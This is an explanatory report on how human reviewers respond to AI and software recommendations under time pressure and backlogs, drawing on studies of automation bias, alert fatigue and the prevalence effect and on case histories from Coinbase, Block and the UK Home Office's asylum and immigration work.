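When AI advice is available, a hurried reviewer can follow it instead of guessing. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked unaided, then two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each image. In each round, they judged half of the images against a 10-second countdown.

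Without AI, the countdown raised participants' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also relied more on the AI's advice when time was short. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer.

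The researchers then counted how often a participant gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI one, a form of automation bias. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to establish a difference. The 7% rate also understates how often wrong AI advice misled participants, because the 280 assessments include images on which the AI was right.

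Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, ran a similar test with 129 members of the public. Participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether the faces belonged to the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again.

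The aid raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%, and it helped most when the faces were on screen for only 2 seconds. Participants changed their verdict on 17.7% of those trials, compared with 14.8% at 10 seconds. When the system was wrong, its advice cut accuracy by 44% at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. However, the system made only two errors at each speed, and the differences between speeds were not statistically significant. At every speed, people with the aid were less accurate than the system alone.

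In both experiments, people followed the advice more when hurried, and the result was tolerable because the advice was useful. But in a review queue where most flags are false, a reviewer who responded to time pressure by accepting flags would usually be wrong.

Researchers disagree about how generally time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, treats the link as firm enough to test the measure. If the measure works, people with one hour for a coding task should score higher than people with four. Rosbach and colleagues call the earlier findings mixed and cite a 2022 study in which people relied on automation less when time was critical.

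More time does not reliably help people use advice better. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer rejected more wrong AI advice, but they also rejected more right advice. They chose how long to take, so some of this may be because harder cases took longer. Participants facing higher stakes took longer but tended to accept more wrong advice, though that difference was not statistically significant.

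A countdown is also a crude substitute for a backlog. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, pressure in a real pathology department usually comes from the number of cases rather than a clock on the screen. Their participants had no waiting patients to consider.

### Why a careful reviewer checks less when the queue is long

Thinking about who is waiting next can be enough to make a reviewer check less, even one who is neither tired nor careless. Bartolucci and Vivo show this in a model of AI-assisted work where a reviewer decides how long to spend on each AI draft and errors return for repair.

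The reviewer glances at a draft, notices warning signs such as vague citations or a missing calculation, and forms an estimate π of the probability that it contains an error. An error that escapes costs K. Each hour of review costs θ, because it delays every other task in the queue. Review removes the remaining risk at a rate κ, quickly at first and then more slowly, so after r hours the risk has fallen to π × e^(−κr). The reviewer wants the smallest total of review cost and expected loss:

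θ × r + K × π × e^(−κr)

At the start, an additional hour of review would save losses at a rate of κ × K × π and cost θ. It is worth starting only if the saving is larger, which gives a cut-off:

π* = θ ÷ (κK)

The reviewer passes drafts whose risk π is below the cut-off π* without checking them. Above the cut-off, the best review time is (1 ÷ κ) × log(π ÷ π*), so riskier drafts get more time, but each equal increase in risk adds less time than the one before.

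Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workplaces that receive the same number of drafts. In the second, risky drafts are more common. They take more work, the queue lengthens, and θ rises from 0.426 to 1.316. With κ and K both set at 2, the cut-off rises from 0.106 to 0.329. Putting those values into the formula shows what happens to individual drafts:

| Estimated risk of an error | Review time, shorter queue | Review time, longer queue | Risk left, shorter queue | Risk left, longer queue |
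|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 19 minutes | none | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 46 minutes | 13 minutes | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 27 minutes | 11% | 33% |

The reviewer stops checking a draft once its remaining risk falls to the cut-off, so every checked draft has the same remaining risk. That risk is three times as high in the second workplace as in the first. Neither team is close to overload, with utilisation at 50% in the first and 62% in the second. Bartolucci and Vivo consider the most troubling part of the result to be that the riskier workplace also applies the looser standard. Busy periods often bring harder cases too.

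The figures illustrate a mechanism and do not come from observed reviewers. Whether the mechanism is a problem depends largely on K. If K covers all the harm from an escaped error, checking less is the right response to a long queue, because waiting also harms the people in it. If the reviewer counts only half of the harm, perhaps because it falls partly on customers or patients, the cut-off doubles at the same θ. The reviewer can then check too little even when the queue is short.

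The rule also depends on the reviewer's first glance. A draft with an error but no visible warning signs gets a low π and passes unread, however serious the error is. In a screening pipeline, the software's score would probably be the main warning sign, so reviewers would spend the least time on the cases the software had scored too low.

### Fatigue and closure quotas

Fatigue and quotas can also reduce checking, but in different patterns. A reviewer following Bartolucci and Vivo's rule protects the riskiest cases and returns to longer checks as soon as the queue shortens. A tired reviewer cuts checks without a plan, so errors can fall on any case and continue after the rush has passed.

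The surgery data fit fatigue better than a deliberate trade-off between speed and quality. Load on its own had no statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital, but overwork did. When load had run ten points above its usual level over the preceding week, the risk of dying in hospital rose by about 2.2 percentage points, from a base of 6.8%. Overworked staff were also slower, so haste cannot explain the extra deaths. However, the hospital's records did not include daily staffing, so the researchers could only allow for the difference between weekdays and weekends.

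AI does not clearly relieve this kind of strain. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a Chinese survey of 6,726 radiologists in which 40.9% of those using AI had burnout, compared with 38.6% of those not using it. The additional risk was greater for AI users with high workloads. A second Chinese survey found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. Neither survey can establish cause. Pooled results from 12 studies showed no significant time savings on imaging work.

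Some of the strain may come from how managers use the time AI is supposed to save. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* analyses clinicians' forum posts, in which one participant predicted that administrators would respond by increasing case volume. Another expected to have to check everything the tool produced while managers demanded more speed. The posts describe a mechanism but don't show how common it is.

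A closure quota rewards reviewers for finished files, regardless of quality. This gives them a personal reason to avoid long reviews even when no case is waiting, and the incentive is strongest as the counting period ends. The US patent office enforces its time allowances through a quota that it checks every two weeks and at the end of each quarter. Under a quota, hasty decisions should cluster before the count and favour whichever outcome closes a file fastest. Drug approvals cluster similarly before the FDA's deadlines, although the FDA counts decisions made on time and does not set quotas for individual reviewers.

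The right fix depends on why reviewers are speeding up. Rest would help tired reviewers but not those rushing to meet a quota. Removing the quota would not change how a reviewer works if they are weighing the time each check takes against the cases still waiting.

### When speed does little harm

Even where load shortened hospital stays, the increase in deaths could be very small. Kc and Terwiesch estimated that a 10% rise in load led the unit to discharge patients 0.7 days early on average. Leaving a day early raised the odds of death within 30 days by 14%, but fewer than 1% of discharged patients died in that period, so the early discharges accounted for less than one additional death per 1,000 cases. The unit's usual length of stay seems to have included some slack, and some review queues may have slack too.

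Speed also does less harm when software removes work that the expert did not need to do. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* describes a randomised trial of 585 heart ultrasound examinations over 38 days in Japan. With AI taking measurements, each examination took 13.0 minutes instead of 14.3, and staff completed 16.7 a day instead of 14.1. Image quality improved and the operators reported less fatigue. Cardiologists finalised every report without knowing which examinations had used AI. Unlike reading a scan in half the time, this speed-up came from automating measurements, and a specialist still fully reviewed each case.

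Busy staff may also gain the most from AI help. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, clinicians rated how well assessments went with and without an AI report on the patient. On a scale of 0 to 6, their average rating was 4.0 without the report and 4.6 with it, and the gain was larger for those with heavier assessment workloads. These ratings are the clinicians' opinions of their own work, so they can rise without any change in accuracy.

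Experience offsets some of the effect of time pressure. In the tumour-cell study, each step up in experience lowered pathology staff's reliance on AI by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale, about as much as the countdown raised it. Experienced radiologists also resist wrong suggestions better, but they are still often misled. In a 27-person experiment that Sánchez reviews, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced readers.

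The patent office shows how an organisation can waste its reviewers' experience. It gives its most senior examiners the least time per application, presumably because they work faster. In some of their analyses, Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners became stricter with each year of service, but that their grant rates jumped at each promotion that cut their time per application. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), the two researchers later reported that examiners at grade 14 had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7. They estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

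## How flags and recommendations shape the reviewer's judgement

The software's first pass would cause some reviewer errors even if reviewers had unlimited time. Sorting the cases changes how common true cases are among those a reviewer reads. As reviewers work through flagged cases, they learn how often a flag is worth heeding, and a recommendation shows them an answer before they have thought about the case.

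The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings because most earlier ones were false. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

Automation bias, alert fatigue and the prevalence effect are separate problems, though people often lump them together as complacency. Reviewers with alert fatigue give the software too little weight and those with automation bias give it too much, so a manager who tells staff to be more sceptical of the system may reduce automation bias but deepen alert fatigue. The prevalence effect does not depend on software.

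### Missing what rarely appears

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target and varied how often one was there. People missed 7% of targets when half of the displays held one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same pattern in searches for road hazards, weapons in luggage and cancers in mammograms. Training does not remove the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and US airport screeners were susceptible too.

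Targets are often rarer in practice than in the laboratory. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In older vigilance research, people watched for brief signals that they could miss by blinking. A mammogram, however, stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, so a radiologist who misses a rare cancer has usually chosen when to stop looking.

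People may miss rare targets because, after many empty displays, they demand more evidence before they answer "present". In eye-tracking studies, searchers often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether people miss rare targets because their attention drifts. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else.

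People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and the increase was larger in the group that rarely saw one. In most of the statistical comparisons, mind wandering alone explained the misses about as well as mind wandering and target rarity together. Despite their paper's title, Dewis and colleagues conclude only that mind wandering explains much of the effect of rarity, partly because the competing models fitted almost equally well. People also took slightly longer to clear an empty display when their minds had wandered, so a long review time in a log is poor evidence that the reviewer was paying attention.

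More time may not help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Forcing people to respond more slowly failed, as did having two people search together. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of displays in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also raised false alarms. Seeding a review queue with test cases uses the same idea.

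A first pass changes how common true cases are in each pile. In the 10,000-case example, their share rises from 1% to 15% in the flagged pile and falls to about 0.1%, or one in 940, in the cleared pile. Reviewers of the flagged pile should therefore miss fewer true cases than they would in the unsorted stream, but they should also raise more false alarms. Reviewers of the cleared pile are looking for cases that are nearly ten times rarer than in the unsorted stream.

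In a pure screening pipeline nobody reads the cleared pile, so the second change is harmless. It matters under triage, where a radiologist reads every scan and the bleeds that the software missed sit among hundreds of normal scans. It also matters for quality checks. A person re-examining 1,000 cleared cases would have about one true case to find, and at Wolfe's miss rate would have a 30% chance of overlooking it.

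Sorting also makes old benchmarks misleading. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that software which groups mammograms by risk can change how suspicious a finding must look before a radiologist acts on it. Hospitals judge radiologists' recall and detection rates against figures from unsorted screening. A radiologist who reads only the high-risk group could look worse or better against those figures for reasons unrelated to skill.

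### Dismissing warnings that are usually false

Unlike the prevalence effect, in which a person fails to see the target, alert fatigue leads people to dismiss warnings they have seen. The classic example is clinical software that interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

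Those figures alone do not measure fatigue. In the 10,000-case example, 85% of flags are false, so a reviewer who overrode exactly those would make no mistakes. A 90% override rate is alarming if half of the alerts were right, but reassuring if only a tenth were. It would be evidence of fatigue if reviewers also overrode true alerts, or if they began to override a kind of alert they used to heed as the total number of alerts rose.

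When precision is low, a reviewer can miss a true case through inattention as well as distrust. At 15% precision, a reviewer opens six or seven flags for each true case. At a base rate of 0.1%, that rises to about 56, and a reviewer who decides 50 flags a day would see no true cases on roughly two days in five. Reviewing flags is then itself a low-prevalence search, in which attention can lapse.

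Direct evidence on AI tools in hospitals is thin. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals. Tools that write up consultations tended to reduce workload, though mostly among volunteers who had adopted them early. Tools that read images or advise on decisions had mixed results, and some increased workload. Gong, Bang and Lee rated that evidence as very low certainty. They also cite a test of a model for predicting sepsis in children, in which staff reported more work and alert fatigue, although the designers had expected less. None of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure automation bias or the burden of checking AI output, so the review cannot show whether a heavier workload is linked to worse decisions.

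### Following advice that is wrong

Experiments on automation bias usually give people deliberately wrong advice and compare their answers with those they give after correct advice or none. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them a suggested rating for each. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

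| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists when the advice was bad but made almost no difference when it was good. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working product, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high. The figures therefore show how radiologists respond to advice presented as an AI's, but they do not predict how many cancers a hospital would miss.

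False alarms can mislead readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked a harmless spot, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience protected the aneurysm readers better than the mammogram readers, perhaps because someone who knows the normal anatomy can examine a marked spot and rule it out, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category gives no specific spot to check. But with 30 readings in each group, chance could also account for much of the difference.

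Wrong AI advice can worsen reviewers' decisions even when it has no clear effect on how they read a case. In the 2026 simulation *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents (doctors in specialist training) rated breast images and then chose how to manage the patient while shown a wrong AI risk estimate. Their ratings did not get worse by a statistically significant amount, but their management decisions clearly did. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the AI. They gave a wrong rating but chose the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. An auditor who checked only the ratings would have missed the worse management decisions.

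People may not learn from experience that the advice is poor. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers who want the European Union to require tests of human oversight describe an experiment in which participants kept using poor algorithmic recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

#### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Hiring poses a harder problem because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. The researchers made the competing candidates about equally qualified, and signalled race through names and membership of student and heritage groups. In some scenarios, a simulated AI favoured one racial group at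 rates the researchers had measured in real language models. In others, it recommended only candidates from that group.

Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they chose candidates from the group it favoured up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, so participants were not merely using the AI as an excuse for their own prejudices. Some participants followed the recommendations despite having a low opinion of them.

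This is only partly automation bias in the strict sense. When candidates are equally qualified, nothing in their CVs contradicts the advice, and using it to break a tie is reasonable. The discrimination is in the pattern across many decisions, which a reviewer who sees one set of CVs at a time cannot easily notice. Even careful human review of each case therefore offers little protection against this kind of error.

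Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's research centre reached a similar result with a different method in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well on an earlier task. Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

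The warning did not change how closely participants followed the advice. Without AI advice, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them and also shifted choices against Italians.

Yet participants barely followed either system. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe them as averse to algorithms, the opposite of automation bias. The two findings are compatible because a small average shift in one direction is enough to change who gets hired over thousands of decisions, even if most reviewers believe they are ignoring the machine.

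Wilson's participants may have followed the advice much more closely because their candidates differed in little but the signals of race. The applicants in the European study differed in education, income and interview score, which gave people their own grounds for choosing. If so, advice has the most influence when the rest of the file gives the reviewer the least to go on, and a well-designed pipeline sends those cases to people.

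### When reviewers overrule wrong scores

The best-known evidence that reviewers don't always defer to software comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there see a software-generated risk score when they decide which reports the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. The workers changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

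These were real decisions by experienced staff, so they carry more weight than decisions in a simulated task. Unlike many of the experimental participants, call workers also have a source of information separate from the score. They hear the caller's account of what happened and can notice when a low score accompanies an alarming story. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had an image and a suggestion about the same image, and the participants in Wilson's had CVs from which they could not tell who was better.

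Allegheny shows that reviewers can catch some wrong scores, but not that they catch most of them. Wrong scores caused by a fault may be easier to spot than those caused by the model having learned something false, because a fault can produce a number that makes no sense for the family in question, while the model's ordinary errors tend to be plausible.

### What the screen makes easy

Reviewers also respond to how much work each answer takes. The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. The training materials mention deportations and immigration bail conditions. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which analyses documents the campaign group obtained through freedom-of-information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation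 but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The effect of that extra work can be put in numbers. Suppose an official counts a wrong decision as costing K, whichever way it goes, and the explanation for a rejection costs e in time and effort. If the official thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability q, accepting it has an expected cost of q × K, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × K + e. Rejecting is the better choice only when

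q > ½ + e ÷ (2K)

If explaining a rejection takes no effort, the official rejects any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If the burden of explaining, e, is a fifth of the harm from a wrong decision, K, the official needs to be 60% sure the recommendation is wrong. If e equals K, the official never rejects a recommendation. A backlog raises e, because each minute spent writing delays the cases still waiting. K is the harm as the official feels it, which may be much less than the harm to the person facing removal. Patent examiners have a similar incentive to grant applications.

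Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff consider each recommendation and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It described IPIC as a set of business rules that is not trained and makes no decisions. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* reports that in October 2026 the Home Office responded to an Open Rights Group report on its use of AI in asylum and migration cases by saying that AI does not replace human decisions.

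Both accounts can be true, because an official can make every decision without a target and still find one answer easier to give than the other. A statement from representatives of people affected, which Privacy International published with a later complaint to the regulator, says that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons. The design permits this, and without reasons nobody can tell afterwards whether the official thought about the case.

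Asking reviewers to justify overrides gives a manager something to check. This is useful because Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants sometimes overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences. But it doesn't justify asking for reasons only when reviewers disagree with the AI. Extra steps also don't always prevent overrides, since the Allegheny workers overrode wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval.

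#### A summary at the top of the file

A summary influences the reviewer even when it recommends nothing. The Disclosure and Barring Service decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in the UK. Employers and others refer people to it, and a caseworker takes a first look at each referral. In October 2026 the government published a transparency record for a tool that reads the evidence in a referral and writes a summary, with citations to the original documents. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. The summary is attached automatically when the caseworker first opens the case.

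According to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision. It lists this risk: "Caseworkers may place undue reliance on AI generated summaries." The planned safeguards are training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that these safeguards mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. Before release, the DBS tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. It has published no accuracy figure.

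About 16 caseworkers handle about 1,200 referrals a month, or three or four each per working day. If that is their whole job, they have around two hours per referral, compared with 9.6 minutes in the ten-reviewer example. They should have time to read the documents, but a clean summary may make reading them seem unnecessary. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text from a language model makes automation bias more likely, because it sounds more certain than it should, but found no study that had tested this directly.

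Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. The tool's automated checks test whether each statement in a summary follows from the passages the software retrieved. As Illingworth points out, a summary could leave out a page of the referral and still pass, with every citation leading to the right place. A caseworker who checks the citations therefore won't learn what is missing.

The DBS writes to anyone it proposes to bar, sets out the information it relies on and allows eight weeks for a reply. It sends no letter if a missing page leads a caseworker to close a referral at the first look.

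### What a 99% agreement rate can prove

If an organisation reports that its reviewers agree with the software 99% of the time, managers may take this as proof that the software is accurate, and critics may take it as proof that the reviewers aren't paying attention. The agreement rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

Let a be the share of recommendations that are right, R the share of right recommendations that reviewers accept, and W the share of wrong ones that they accept. Then

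agreement = a × R + (1 − a) × W

If reviewers override 100 of 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, they agree with the software 99% of the time. That figure alone does not determine the results, which also depend on how accurate the software is and which recommendations the reviewers override.

| Recommendations that are right | Where the 100 overrides fall | Right ones accepted (R) | Wrong ones accepted (W) | Wrong final decisions |
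|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | All on wrong recommendations | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 99% | At random | 99% | 99% | 198 |
| 90% | All on wrong recommendations | 100% | 90% | 900 |
| 90% | At random | 99% | 99% | 1,080 |

Reviewers who override at random make an accurate system worse. If software decides 10,000 cases with 99% accuracy and reviewers override 100 of those decisions at random, they would on average correct one error and add 99, raising the total from 100 to 198.

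A reviewer who defers blindly accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often, so R equals W. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment came close to this. They accepted 79.7% of the right suggestions and, if all their errors on mammograms with wrong suggestions came from following the advice, 80.2% of the wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists accepted 82.3% of the right suggestions and at most 54.5% of the wrong ones. Overall agreement across the 40 mammograms would have been about 80% for the inexperienced group and at most 74% for the very experienced group, a much smaller gap than in how often they accepted wrong suggestions.

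The agreement rate becomes informative once the organisation knows how accurate its software is. Reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of recommendations they override, so if 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 1%, at least nine in ten errors go through. In the 10,000-case example, where 85% of flags are false, a 99% agreement rate would mean that reviewers overrode about six of the 585 flags and wrongly acted on at least 489 harmless cases.

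Measuring W requires a set of recommendations known to be wrong. If the software is right 99% of the time, an auditor has to re-examine about 5,000 decisions to find 50 wrong recommendations, and needs a better source of truth than the reviewer had. Many fields have no such source. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the company that builds a system and the employer that uses it may disagree about what a fair outcome is, so it is unclear whose view the reviewer should be correcting towards. Without an agreed true outcome, it is hard to show that the software unduly influenced anyone, and expert testimony appears to be the only workable proof for now.

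Wilson and colleagues compared the choices people made with and without a recommendation, so they did not need to know who the best candidate was. An employer could do the same by withholding the recommendation from a random sample of cases. If reviewers reach the same mix of decisions either way, the software is probably not influencing them overall. If the mix differs, the size of the difference measures the software's influence, although someone still has to judge whether that influence improved the decisions.

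## What happened when organisations cleared backlogs fast

Most experiments on hurried or misled reviewers last a few hours, while clearing a real backlog takes months. Outsiders rarely learn how good the decisions made during a clearance were. Two exceptions are the clearances at Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, and at the UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims. In each, a regulator or an inspector later examined the organisation's own quality checks. People rather than AI decided the cases in both.

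### Coinbase's 100,000 alerts

Like a bank, Coinbase has to monitor its customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. It handled 25 times as many transactions in November 2021 as in January 2020, and had too few staff to keep up with the alerts. By the end of 2021, more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, many of them months old, and 14,000 customers were waiting for the deeper background check that high-risk accounts require. These figures come from *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc*, the January 2023 consent order that settled the case with the New York State Department of Financial Services.

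In late 2021, Coinbase told the regulator that it could clear the alerts by the end of February 2022. It hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" them, and in April 2022 it reported that it had resolved the backlog.

Coinbase's own quality staff had found serious problems in some contractors' work by March. In May, the company hired an audit firm to check three contractors that had cleared about 73,000 alerts. The auditors reported in July that more than half of the alerts they sampled failed the quality check. For one contractor, 96% of a sample of 186 alerts of one kind failed, and Coinbase decided to review all of the roughly 11,000 alerts that contractor had cleared. In August, it decided to do the same with about 41,000 alerts from a second contractor, which had a 73% failure rate on one kind of alert. In all, Coinbase had to review about 52,000 alerts a second time,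 roughly half as many as had been waiting at the end of 2021.

The regulator learned of the problems only in July, although Coinbase had been under a formal agreement with it since February. It found that Coinbase's training was inadequate for so many new people and that the company did not properly track who attended. The contractors were supposed to check the quality of their own work, but they did not always do so to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks.

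A decision can fail a quality check even if the reviewer didn't miss a crime. If 70% to 95% of monitoring alerts are false, the estimate on Swift's website, a contractor who dismissed all 186 sampled alerts unread would have been right about at least 130 of them. Unless that kind of alert was unusually precise, most of the failures must have been decisions without a proper investigation or record, rather than wrong outcomes. But nobody could tell from such files which decisions were right. At the same rates, the 11,000 alerts would have included between 550 and 3,300 true cases.

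The New York State Department of Financial Services did not publish the second review's findings. The department did identify possible money laundering, suspected activity related to child sexual abuse material and potential drug trafficking that Coinbase should have caught sooner. It blamed the backlog for these delays, so the wait for review may have caused some of them, rather than careless reviewing. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance, though the settlement also covered other failings.

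### Block's backlog, which stayed

Leaving alerts to wait also causes problems. Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, had about 18,000 unprocessed alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *In the Matter of Block, Inc*. Block had failed to predict how many alerts its growing customer base would produce. It had also installed new monitoring tools that flagged more transactions, which added to the backlog.

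Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it to the authorities. Between February 2021 and September 2022, the average time from alert to report was 129 days, and some reports took more than a year. An average of 70 days passed before a case investigation began. These averages cover only alerts that ended in a report, not those that analysts dismissed. Suspicious activity could continue on the platform during the delays.

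The regulator also objected to one of Block's thresholds. For one of its two data suppliers, the system raised an alert on a Bitcoin transfer only if the recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected with terrorism, and it blocked transfers automatically only above 10%. Any such transfer is illegal, and Block had no risk analysis to justify the settings. Block paid $40 million in April 2025 (BankersOnline, *Block, Inc. to pay $40M for failures in BSA/AML program*, 2025). That penalty, like Coinbase's, covered several failings, so the two sums do not show whether the regulator considers a slow review worse than a bad one.

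### The UK's drive to clear older asylum claims

In the UK, Home Office officials make the first decision on asylum claims, and most people they refuse appeal to a tribunal. The backlog of first decisions reached 132,000 applications in 2022 (Cuibus, Walsh and Sumption, 2026, *The UK's asylum backlog*). In December 2022, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised to clear the "legacy" claims, those made before 28 June 2022, by the end of 2023. He also promised to double the number of decision makers and triple their output.

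In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Neal (2024), then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes how the department went about clearing its backlog, which his team inspected while the work was under way. The department first picked out adults from Afghanistan, Eritrea, Libya, Syria and Yemen, nationalities whose claims had succeeded more than 95% of the time in 2022. It sent them a questionnaire so that officials could grant most claims without an interview. This resembles the upper threshold in a two-threshold pipeline, with nationality in place of a software score. By late October 2023, officials had granted protection to 13,211 of the 15,650 people in this group and refused 128.

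For other claimants, the department changed how officials worked:

- **Targets.** Officials had individual monthly targets, and some units had to report their progress twice a day. Average output rose from four interviews or decisions a month to ten.
- **Interviews.** From March 2023, officials were supposed to finish a straightforward interview within two hours.
- **Training.** The department split its nine-week course so that new officials could start work after learning only to interview or only to decide.
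- **Supervision.** New officials could work without full checks after three good decisions instead of five. For grants, a conversation that nobody had to record replaced the written second check.

The department also reduced its quality checks. It aimed to re-examine a random 3.5% of decisions, but missed this target every month from November 2022 to September 2023. A senior manager put the rate at 1.67% in September. Another manager said the checks were on hold so that the specialists who did them could support new staff.

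Officials could also remove a claim from the queue by treating it as withdrawn, for example because the person had missed an interview. Withdrawals made up 22% of the outcomes that Neal counted between June 2022 and October 2023. An internal review in February 2023 examined 49 claims that officials withdrew without a request from the claimant, and found 28 unsatisfactory. In three cases, the department's letter about a missed interview had the same date and time as the interview. Even so, the department quality-checked only one withdrawal in the following months.

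The Migration Observatory's *The UK's Asylum Backlog* (2023) reports that about 24,000 asylum claims were withdrawn in 2023, more than four times as many as in 2022. Half of the claims withdrawn in the year to September 2023 had re-entered the system, according to a Home Office letter cited by Cuibus and colleagues. About 15% had led to a grant of legal status, and 35% were waiting for a first decision again.

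### Quality scores and appeals

The Home Office scores sampled decisions from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 mean only minor errors, and the department aims for 75% of decisions to meet that standard. A 3 means at least one significant error, and a 4 means a more serious error in a decision whose outcome is probably right. A 5 usually means the outcome is probably wrong, though it also covers serious failures in areas such as safeguarding.

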